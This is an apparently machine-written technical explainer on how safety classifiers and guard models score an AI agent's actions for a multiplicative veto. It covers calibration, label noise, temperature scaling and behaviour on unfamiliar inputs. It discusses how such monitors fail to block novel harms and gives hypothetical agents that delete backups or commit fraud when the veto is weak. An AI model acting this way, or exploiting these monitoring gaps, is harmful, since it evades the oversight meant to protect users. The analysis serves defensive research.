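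Even perfect calibration within every group would not protect equally against harms in each group. Suppose 10% of file deletions and 0.1% of file reads are harmful, and the classifier detects a warning sign that is 1,000 times as likely in a harmful action as in a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, a deletion with this sign should score 0.009 and a read with it should score 0.5. Both scores are correct, but a harmful read with this sign gets a veto strength of only 2.

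*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores cannot be calibrated in two groups and also have the same average in both groups for positive cases and for negative cases, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. A veto needs only low enough scores for harmful options, not equal averages, so the theorem does not rule one out. But it does mean that where harm is rare, a calibrated classifier needs stronger evidence to give a very low score.

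### Kinds of harm with no examples

Neither multicalibration nor a low grouping loss can be guaranteed for a kind of action that has no labelled examples. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether revoking the key is harmful. If the training data contain no key revocations, the data are the same in both worlds, and so is any classifier trained on them. Its score for revoking the key is therefore wrong in at least one of the worlds, and more data on the kinds of action already covered would not help.

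Research on multicalibration under changing conditions gives more reason for optimism. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that a multicalibrated predictor remains optimal when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not, provided the set of groups is rich enough to capture the density ratio. This ratio is how much more common each input is in the new setting than in the old. The result can help if key revocations were rare in training and become common in use, but if they never occurred in training, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) likewise describes adaptation to new domains that remain structurally related to the training data.

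A classifier may still score a novel harm correctly, because the harm resembles known ones in a way the network has learned to recognise. This kind of generalisation is common and useful, but it depends on an assumption about which actions are alike, and calibration on familiar cases does not test that assumption.

Good discrimination is not sufficient either. A classifier that gives every harmful option 0.6 and every safe option 0.9 separates them perfectly, but a harmful option is still chosen if it is more than 1.5 times as useful as the safe one. This is easy to fix with labelled data, because rescaling the scores to near 0 and near 1 produces a strong veto. Rescaling cannot fix the classifier that gives 100 harmful options the same score as 998,999 safe ones. The claim that a soft veto is only as good as its classifier's calibration is therefore too weak. The classifier must distinguish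 harmful options from safe ones, including options of unfamiliar kinds, and must score the harmful ones as close to zero as their actual risk warrants.

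## How a neural classifier produces very small probabilities

A neural classifier turns an action into a list of numbers called features, adds them up using learned weights, and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds z, and the sigmoid function does the conversion:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the server agent's classifier starts at a log-odds of +3, because most actions are acceptable. It subtracts 4 if an action deletes data and another 5.9 if no other copy exists. Deleting the backups then has a log-odds of −6.9 and an acceptability score of 0.001. If the network fails to detect that there is no other copy, the log-odds is −1 and the score is 0.27. Very small scores do come from adding up several pieces of evidence in this way, although real features rarely have such clear meanings.

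A score of 0.000001 corresponds to a log-odds of −13.8. Near zero, each drop of 2.3 in the log-odds divides the score by ten, so going from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes as much evidence as going from 0.5 to 0.001.

The sigmoid never reaches zero, but rounding can still produce a score of zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. A harm probability of 0.999 is therefore rounded to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives an acceptability score of exactly 0, which unintentionally makes the soft veto absolute. Computing the score directly from the log-odds avoids the problem.

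### Reading the score off a guard model

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Its output is text, so the probability has to come from the step before, in which the model computes a number (also called a logit) for every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual method, which takes the logits of the two label tokens and ignores the rest:

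s = e^z(safe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

This score is the sigmoid of z(safe) − z(unsafe), so the difference between the two logits is the log-odds. The division rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, so the score doesn't show how likely the model was to produce either label. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.002, "unsafe" 0.0001 and everything else the remaining 0.9979, the score is still 0.95.

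Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models and found that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one set of prompts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. Veto strength varies widely within that range. For example, it is 10 at 90% confidence in harm and a million at 99.9999%.

They also tested a single space as the user's prompt. WildGuard's probability of "safe" was 99.5% and Aegis-Guard-Defensive's was 29.4%. Llama-Guard's was 75.5% for the space and 18.2% for the single word "unsafe". In another test, they paired harmful and harmless prompts with a blank response and had the models classify the response. Llama-Guard3's average probability of "safe" for the blank response was 62.9% after harmless prompts but 16.4% after harmful ones. An agent using 16.4% as an acceptability score would apply a veto strength of about 6 to doing nothing.

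### Why training pushes scores towards zero

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a harmful example the loss is −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability given to "safe", and its slope with respect to the log-odds is s. Training therefore pushes the log-odds down 500 times as hard when s is 0.5 as when s is 0.001. The push weakens as s falls but never reaches zero.

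Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads for a linear classifier whose training examples can be separated without error. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, because doubling the weights of a classifier that already gets everything right always lowers it further. Under gradient descent, the weights after t steps are approximately

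w(t) = ŵ · ln t

where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. For the harmful examples nearest the boundary, the log-odds falls as −ln t, so the score falls in proportion to 1/t. Training ten times as long divides it by ten. For examples twice as far from the boundary, it divides the score by a hundred.

So whether a clearly harmful action gets 0.001 or 0.0001 may depend on when the developer stopped training. The theorem assumes a fixed step size and no penalty on large weights, and it extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting. But large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly, and then more extreme outputs lower the loss in the same way. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) contrasts the theoretical loss, which the true probabilities minimise, with the loss on a finite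 sample, which is lowest when the network separates the examples with extreme outputs.

The standard account of overconfidence in deep networks is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave this explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old one. During part of a similar deep network's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by test cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and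 in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown causation.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models are consistently underconfident on inputs like those they were trained on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still finds significant miscalibration, usually towards overconfidence. Overconfidence is therefore common, but a designer cannot assume it. When a classifier is overconfident about actions that are in fact harmful, the veto is stronger than the evidence warrants.

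### How labels limit the score

Errors in the training labels work in the opposite direction. As Guo and colleagues note, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels. If annotators mark 1% of clearly harmful actions as acceptable, the average loss on such actions is

−0.99 · ln(1 − s) − 0.01 · ln(s)

and the minimum is at s = 0.01. The loss there is 0.056. At a score of 0.001 it rises to 0.070, and at one in a million to 0.138, because each mislabelled example then costs 13.8. One error in a hundred labels thus limits the veto strength to 100. If safe actions have the same error rate, their best score is 0.99, and a harmful option wins whenever it is more than 99 times as useful as a safe one. The trading agent, which can earn 1,000 times as much from fraud, would commit it.

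A large network can escape this limit by memorising the wrong labels one by one. It can then score most harmful training examples far below 0.01, but the data don't justify scores that low, and new actions that resemble the mislabelled examples may get high scores. If the mislabelled 1% is instead a single kind of harm that annotators always mark as acceptable, a network that can recognise this kind will learn to score it near 1 and all other harms near 0.

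Some apparent errors are disagreements between annotators. If 5 annotators in 100 consider an action acceptable, training a classifier on their individual votes leads to a score of 0.05, while training it on the majority verdict pushes the score towards zero. Recalibrating the classifier afterwards would not usually restore the 5%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard calibration methods all assume a single correct label for each case.

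Label smoothing imposes a similar limit to discourage overconfidence, by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme targets. With smoothing of 0.1 and two classes, the targets are 0.05 and 0.95, so the score that minimises the training loss on clear harm is 0.05, a log-odds of −2.9. Memorising the training examples doesn't remove the limit, because their targets are also 0.05 or 0.95. A clearly acceptable action therefore scores only 19 times as high as a clearly harmful one. To stop the trading agent, the designer would have to raise the acceptability score to a power of at least 2.35.

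In principle the designer can undo the smoothing by subtracting 0.05 from the score and dividing by 0.9, but a veto based on such small corrected scores would depend mostly on noise. A raw score of 0.0505 becomes 0.0006 and one of 0.051 becomes 0.0011, so an error of 0.0005 in the network's output doubles the result. A raw score of 0.049 becomes negative.

### Correcting for how rare harm is

Harmful examples are usually scarce, so developers often train on a set in which half the examples are harmful. This helps the network learn to recognise harm, but it distorts the probabilities. Suppose a classifier trained on such a set gives an action a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in actual use, the odds before seeing any evidence are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The acceptability score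 rises from 0.1 to 0.991, which almost eliminates the veto.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the general rule. If the developer keeps every harmful case and a random fraction π₀ of the safe ones, then

corrected log-odds of harm = log-odds of harm + ln π₀

Balancing a set in which one case in 1,000 is harmful requires π₀ = 1/999, so the correction is −6.9, which equals the log-odds of a score of 0.001. The table shows how the correction changes three scores from a classifier trained on balanced data.

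| Score before correction | One in 10 harmful | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.991 | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the network has to output 0.000001 to get a corrected score of 0.001. Label errors can make that impossible. If annotators mislabel 1% of a balanced training set, a clearly harmful action scores 0.01 at best, and the correction raises this to 0.91 because the formula counts the mislabelled cases as real evidence that such actions are sometimes safe.

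The correction also assumes that only the proportions differ between training and use, and that someone knows the true proportion. For an agent, this is the share of harmful actions among those it considers, which could be far higher when someone is trying to misuse the agent than in ordinary use.

A designer might reasonably leave the correction out. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and allowing a harmful action is 999 times as bad as blocking a safe one, then the right policy is to block every action with an uncorrected score below 0.5. The uncorrected score therefore includes a judgement about the stakes, though the developer who balanced the data probably did not intend one.

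Guard models also have offsets, as the tests with a blank prompt showed. One remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives it on an input without content. After rescaling, this shifts the log-odds by a constant, as the class-balance correction does. For WildGuard, the blank prompt implies a shift of −5.3, which would turn a score of 0.01 into 0.00005. For Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the shift is +0.9, which would turn 0.01 into 0.024. The same raw score could therefore have a veto strength of 20,000 or 42, depending on how the model scores a single space.

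### What temperature scaling does to the veto

Temperature scaling, the most popular remedy for overconfidence, divides every log-odds by a constant T. For a score of 0.001, T = 2 changes the log-odds from −6.9 to −3.45, which raises the score to 0.031 and reduces the veto strength from 1,000 to about 33. At T = 3, the veto strength falls to 11.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that applying a temperature T is the same as raising each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. The rescaling has little effect on small scores, so a temperature of 2 weakens a veto about as much as an exponent w of 0.5 would. When the designer applies a temperature of 2 to the trading agent's classifier, the limit on the fraud's original score drops from 0.00099 to about 0.0000008.

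To choose T, the developer finds the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number worked better on image classifiers than more flexible methods. It reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

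The fitted temperature depends on errors anywhere in the calibration set. Suppose a classifier is 99.9% confident on each of 1,000 held-out cases, half of them harmful, and gets 10 wrong. The best temperature, T = 1.5, lowers its confidence to match its 99% accuracy, which raises the safety score of the harmful cases it detects from 0.001 to 0.01. If all 10 errors were harmful cases scored as safe, then every case it scored at 0.001 was harmful. The temperature still makes the veto on those cases ten times weaker, and it lowers the scores of the missed cases only from 0.999 to 0.99.

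Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, which drives every score to 0 or 1. They consider it more realistic that the calibration set was too small than that the classifier is perfect, and they suggest not letting T go below 1. In a veto, a tiny T would make detected harms almost impossible to choose, but it would also make any harm the small set failed to reveal look perfectly safe.

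Temperature scaling also cannot correct for class balance, because dividing a log-odds of zero by any temperature leaves it at zero. Platt scaling, a more general method, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which the added number is zero.

Many implementations of Platt scaling take the classifier's probability as input instead of its log-odds. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version cannot correct a classifier that has learned its balanced training set perfectly, and they show that using the log-odds fixes the problem for that classifier. Using the probability also makes the corrected log-odds nearly identical across the range that a veto uses. Harm probabilities of 0.999 and 0.999999 differ by only about 0.001, so with a fitted multiplier of 10 the corrected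 log-odds differ by about 0.01, when they should differ by 6.9.

Recalibration is still justified when a classifier is overconfident. If 3% of the actions it scores at 0.001 turn out to be acceptable, then 0.03 is the better estimate, and the original veto strength of 1,000 was never justified. But a designer who recalibrates has to recheck the veto, and may need a larger exponent to restore the protection that overconfidence had provided. The method's benefits are also less certain outside image classification, and Liu and colleagues had mixed results with it on guard models.

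### An early measurement below 1%

An early study of image recognition in poor light gives a partial answer to whether real networks' tiny probabilities match observed frequencies. Hartmann (2018), in *Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks*, took small photographs in ten categories and made each into a short, jittery video with added noise. He trained five copies of a standard network and five of a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. He tested each copy 20 times on 10,000 unseen images, which gave ten million predicted probabilities for each type of network at every frame. He sorted the predictions made at a high noise level into 50 groups of equal size, from lowest to highest, and compared each group's average prediction with how often the category was present.

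Above a probability of about 0.1, predictions and observed frequencies generally matched. Far below that, the predictions shrank much faster than the frequencies. In the recurrent network's lowest group, the average prediction was 4 in a billion, but the category was present in 8 cases per 100,000, which is 20,000 times as often. Hartmann fitted a curve in which the observed frequency levels off as the prediction approaches zero, at about 1 in 100,000 for the recurrent network and 2 in 100,000 for the standard one.

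The evidence for the mismatch is stronger than the evidence for the exact level of the plateau. The recurrent network's fitted minimum is about an eighth of the frequency in its lowest group, so the curve extrapolates beyond the data. If that group contained 2% of the ten million predictions, its frequency rests on about 16 cases, several of which could be the same image tested repeatedly. Hartmann suggested that a plateau would appear if the networks consistently misclassified a few images regardless of the noise. The networks were small by today's standards and classified images of 32 by 32 pixels.

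Hartmann also multiplied the standard network's probabilities from successive frames, as if each frame were independent evidence. On clear images this raised accuracy from 82% to 85%, but it also made the network more likely to rule out the correct category. He attributed this to a slight bias against a category, which repeated multiplication turned into unwarranted certainty. On very noisy images, multiplication helped. Among the lowest fifth of predictions, the share in which the category was actually present fell from 0.39% to 0.17%, although the recurrent network reached 0.022% without multiplication.

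As with other calibration errors, the consequences for a soft veto depend on which end of the scale the plateau affects. Suppose the classifier gives an action an acceptability score of 4 in a billion when the correct score is 8 in 100,000. The veto strength is then 250 million instead of 12,500, but either is enough to stop the trading agent. If 4 in a billion is instead the estimated probability of harm, and the true probability is 8 in 100,000, the action scores almost exactly 1 when it should score 0.99992. Correcting the error would barely change the product, but an agent that took a million such actions would cause about 80 harms when its classifier had predicted almost none.

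## What classifiers do with unfamiliar inputs

Hartmann tested his networks on new images, but the images belonged to the same ten categories as the training data. An agent will also consider kinds of action that are missing from its classifier's training data, such as revoking the encryption key that the backups depend on. Researchers have described networks that become almost certain of one class when given such inputs, and others whose output drifts towards a default that hardly depends on the input. Neither pattern reliably gives a novel harm a score near zero.

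### Certainty far from the training data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for distant inputs. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Then there is a class k for which

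P(class k | αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot come back. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one of them. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest v_k · x and the other logits grows linearly with α, so that class's probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

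A made-up classifier with a single input shows how little the training data may reveal about which class wins. Let x be the number of gigabytes that an action deletes, and suppose the training examples run from 0 to 5. Network A computes the log-odds of "acceptable" as

z_A = 4 − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

and network B has one more unit:

z_B = z_A + 3 · max(0, x − 5)

| Gigabytes deleted | Log-odds, A | Score, A | Log-odds, B | Score, B |
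|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.018 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 10 | −14 | 0.0000008 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | −34 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 11 | 0.99998 |

The networks give the same output on every training example, so their training loss is identical. B's extra unit outputs zero throughout the training range, so its gradient is zero and plain gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. For a deletion of 20 gigabytes, A applies an enormous veto, while B applies practically none. The theorem guarantees certainty in some class, but not necessarily in "harmful".

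Small trained networks show the same dependence on chance. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seed, to label the input 0 as class 0 and the input 1 as class 1. Their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, which were absent from the training data, depended heavily on the seed. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made these predictions much more consistent.

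Temperature scaling does not remove the problem, because log-odds that grow without limit still do so after division by a constant. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design that compares each input with the training points. In these older networks, a training point's influence fades with distance, so an input far from all of them gets about the same probability for every class. Hein and colleagues regard this as the minimum to expect of a classifier. In a safety classifier with two classes, though, it means an acceptability score of about 0.5.

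The theorem has limits too, since it applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely, and pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, averaged 95% confidence on new photographs from those categories, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on blurred noise. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 99% on digits, 82% on letters and 46% on noise. With ten classes, confidence should be 10% when the input gives no evidence for one class over another.

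They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the training data. When they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of these images still produced a confidence above 95%. Valid inputs can therefore produce extreme confidence, although the theorem does not imply that they must.

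The theorem does not apply to some modern designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's features to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. The language models behind guard models use this kind of normalisation, so only measurement can show how they behave. Bounded logits can still produce extreme probabilities. Log-odds limited to between −20 and 20, for example, allow an estimated harm probability as low as two in a billion.

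The type of unit also matters. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against assuming that results for ReLU carry over to smoother units such as GELU, a common alternative. The GELU network they measured grew in both directions, even though a single GELU unit keeps growing in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

### Drift towards a default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions tend to approach a constant as high-dimensional inputs, such as images and text, become less like the training data. This challenges the idea that networks are usually overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The constant is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier trained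 with cross-entropy, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

They tested this on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of everyday objects, pictures of furniture in other styles, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a separate model, trained for the task, could tell the new inputs from the training data. As unfamiliarity rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the constant answer. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

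The evidence is stronger for images than for text. Only one dataset, the product reviews, contained text. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. That selection could by itself lower the average confidence, since models tend to assign lower confidence to the cases they get wrong.

Kang and colleagues propose that training shapes each layer's weights so that the layer responds mainly to a few directions in the space of features. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features that point in other directions, so less of the signal gets through each layer and the features shrink on the way to the output. The output then comes mostly from the network's biases, the constants that it adds whatever the input is, and these roughly reproduce the constant answer. The team observed each of these steps in trained image networks and derived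 a version of the argument for a simplified type of ReLU network.

In a safety classifier that scores the probability that an input is safe, the log-odds is a bias plus the evidence from the features. If half the training examples are harmful, the bias is about 0, and evidence of −6.9 gives a familiar harm a score of 0.001. If a similar but unfamiliar harm has features a tenth as large, its evidence is only −0.69 and its score is 0.33. If only one training example in 1,000 is harmful, the bias is about +6.9, and a familiar harm scores 0.001 only if its evidence is −13.8. A tenth of that evidence gives the unfamiliar harm a log-odds of 5.5 and a score of 0.996.

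The drift has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to make a network misclassify them, its predictions were further from the constant answer than on ordinary digits, and the features were larger. They suggest that the alterations align the features with the network's weights. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards its constant answer when they blurred the pictures but away from it when they added speckles, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

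A safety classifier could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar harm that shares strong features with safe actions. An action that destroys data but has the format of an approved maintenance job might score near 1. An agent that searches through many options is more likely to find such a case. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

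The findings of Kang and colleagues do not contradict the theorem about ReLU networks. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while they studied inputs that stay within the normal range but lack the patterns the network has learned. The measurements by Hein and colleagues are consistent with a partial drift. Confidence was lower on unrelated images than on familiar ones, but in the CIFAR-10 network it was still far above the 10% that a complete drift would produce.

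### What a novel harm would score

Suppose an agent considers a kind of harmful action that its classifier has no examples of. The table gives the score and veto strength for the cases above, assuming the drift is complete.

| Classifier's response | Acceptability score | Veto strength |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the action is harmful | near 0 | very large |
| Certain that the action is acceptable | near 1 | 1 |
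| Default, half of training examples harmful | 0.5 | 2 |
| Default, one in 10 harmful | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Default, one in 1,000 harmful | 0.999 | 1.001 |

If a developer trains on balanced data and then corrects for a true harm rate of one in 1,000, the correction also turns a score of 0.5 into 0.999. To stop the trading agent from committing a new kind of fraud that scores 0.5, the designer would have to raise acceptability scores to a power above 10, which would also distort the agent's choices among harmless actions.

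If a classifier is always certain about novel harmful actions but picks the right class only half the time, it completely vetoes half of them and doesn't veto the rest, so their average score is 0.5. An agent that samples its actions will then take novel harmful actions about as often as it would if each one scored 0.5.

A score of 0.5 may even be the correct estimate, if half of all unfamiliar actions with a given appearance are harmful and the classifier has no other information. But the product rule then only halves the action's usefulness, no matter how large the loss would be.

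Much research on unfamiliar inputs aims for this kind of uncertainty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues write in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that predictions on completely unfamiliar data should have high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over the classes. This is a sensible aim when a person or another system will notice the low confidence and step in. A soft veto doesn't include that step unless the designer adds it, so a method can meet this standard and still let a new kind of harm through.

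### Calibration when conditions change

Many inputs are only partly unfamiliar, such as a blurred photograph of a familiar object. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of improving image networks' calibration on such inputs, using 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose substantially as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks performed best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident predictions for images that contained no digits.

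Averaging an ensemble's scores can weaken a veto. If four networks score a harmful action at 0.001 and a fifth scores it at 0.99, the average is 0.20 and the veto strength falls from 1,000 to 5. A logarithmic pool would give about 0.01. Averaging is more useful when four networks confidently miss the harm and one catches it, since the low score reduces the average to about 0.8, but that is still too high to act as a veto. The networks can also all be wrong together. Rocha and colleagues found that ensembles made confident errors on distant points of a mathematical test curve, although a model with the correct rule could determine the values of those points from the training data.

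More recent methods adjust a classifier's confidence according to how unfamiliar the input is. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested such a method on a small model car whose safety predictor estimates from a camera image whether the car will remain safe. The test conditions were darkness, a blurred camera, biased steering and delayed controls, none of which appeared in the training data. The method sets the temperature according to how badly another network reconstructs the camera image, and averages predictions over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. Its average calibration error across the four conditions was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method they compared it with.

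The method achieved this improvement without retraining the predictor, and it learned its adjustments from artificial distortions that differed from the real ones. Steering faults and delays were also detectable, because they soon took the car to places where the images looked unusual. But a higher temperature still weakens the veto on detected dangers and does little to block missed ones.

Training a model to state its confidence can also help on unfamiliar inputs. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to estimate their chance of success before reasoning about a question and again after answering it. It trains the first estimate on the share of correct answers over several attempts at the same question, and the second on whether that particular answer was correct. On two of three question sets unlike the training data, it had the lowest calibration error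 of the training schemes compared, and it was competitive on the third.

So calibration need not collapse outside the training distribution. But Finlay and colleagues measured confidence in answers to questions, not the probability of harm. They also report improvements in the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues describe this score as insensitive to the predicted probabilities of rare events. For a rare harm, the difference between predicting 0.001 and 0.1 can decide a veto but barely change the Brier score.

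### Training on noise

To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training data and penalise any confident prediction about them. Each training batch is half ordinary labelled images and half noise images, which are made by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. In a stronger version, the training procedure first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises that confidence. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

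| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar categories) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other photographs) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both versions eliminated the network's confidence on ordinary noise without noticeably reducing its accuracy on familiar images. They also helped with house numbers, which look quite different from the training photographs, but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar. A novel harm is probably more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than the noise. For example, a command to revoke an encryption key is short, well-formed and similar to many routine commands.

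The training did not remove the extreme confidence far from the data either. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random images, networks trained with altered noise still reached 99.9% confidence, although this usually took a larger scaling factor. The factor rose from 8 to 45 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Even if the training worked completely, a two-class safety classifier would give unfamiliar actions a score of 0.5. To get a veto, a developer would have to label the noise "harmful" or give it its own class.

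### Adding a class for "none of these"

A classifier with an extra class divides its probability among "acceptable", "harmful" and "none of these", and the acceptability score is the probability of "acceptable" alone. An action that the classifier confidently places in the extra class scores near zero. This treats everything unfamiliar as unacceptable, even if it is harmless.

An ordinary extra class offers no protection far from the data, because any class can win there. Rashid and colleagues therefore square the network's features before computing the extra class's logit, and allow only positive weights:

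z(none) = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

where the g's are the features, the w's the weights and b a constant. The other logits grow in proportion to the features and this one in proportion to their squares, so it eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network, under a mild condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class wins along almost every direction.

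In the example with deleted gigabytes, network B has the features max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 5). Suppose the extra class's logit is 0.1 times the sum of their squares, minus 6, while "acceptable" keeps the logit z_B and "harmful" has a logit of 0. At 1 gigabyte, the extra class barely changes the acceptability score, which is still 0.98. At 10 gigabytes, it lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.026. At 20, it lowers the score from 0.99998 to about 10⁻¹⁸, turning near-certain approval into an overwhelming veto.

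Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. To test it, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. With inputs scaled up 10,000 times, ordinary networks accepted nearly all of them, and networks with the squared features accepted none. An extra class without the squaring was unreliable. After training on digits, for example, it rejected all the inputs scaled in one way but accepted 99.9% of those moved the same distance in random directions.

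Realistic images were harder to reject. On average across six sets of unfamiliar images, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the new method accepted 6% of the images, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 26% and 77%. Adding an extra class without squared features worked about as well (5.7% and 27.5%), so the squaring solves the problem of distant inputs, but most of the gain on realistic images comes from training on miscellaneous images.

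If novel harms escaped detection at the same rates and the veto blocked all the others, a sampling agent would choose novel harmful options about 17 times less often with the CIFAR-10 rate and about 4 times less often with the CIFAR-100 rate. Both reductions are much better than a factor of 2 but far from a factor of 1,000. The threshold also rejects 5% of familiar images, and an agent with such a classifier would lose many new but harmless options. Rashid and colleagues leave language models to future work.

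Another approach is to measure unfamiliarity from the network's inner activations instead of its output. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) group the activation patterns in several layers and compare a new input's pattern with those typical of the predicted class. They report that, in experiments with two image networks, this worked better than existing methods and took a fraction of the computation. A designer could multiply an action's other scores by a measure like this, but the measure would still have to be close to zero for unfamiliar harms, and it would also lower the scores of safe but unfamiliar actions.

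### Making caution the default

If a network's predictions drift towards a constant, a developer can try to choose a constant that leads to cautious decisions. Kang and colleagues did this with image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4 and declining earned 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each choice, and the system took the choice with the highest prediction. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for naming any one category is

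0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

As the images became less familiar, the predicted rewards for naming a category fell towards −3.5 while the predicted reward for declining stayed near 0, so the reward predictor declined more often. A standard classifier trained to output the best choice almost never declined, because declining was never the best choice in its training data. On four datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues do not claim that the reward predictor beats the best existing methods for declining to answer.

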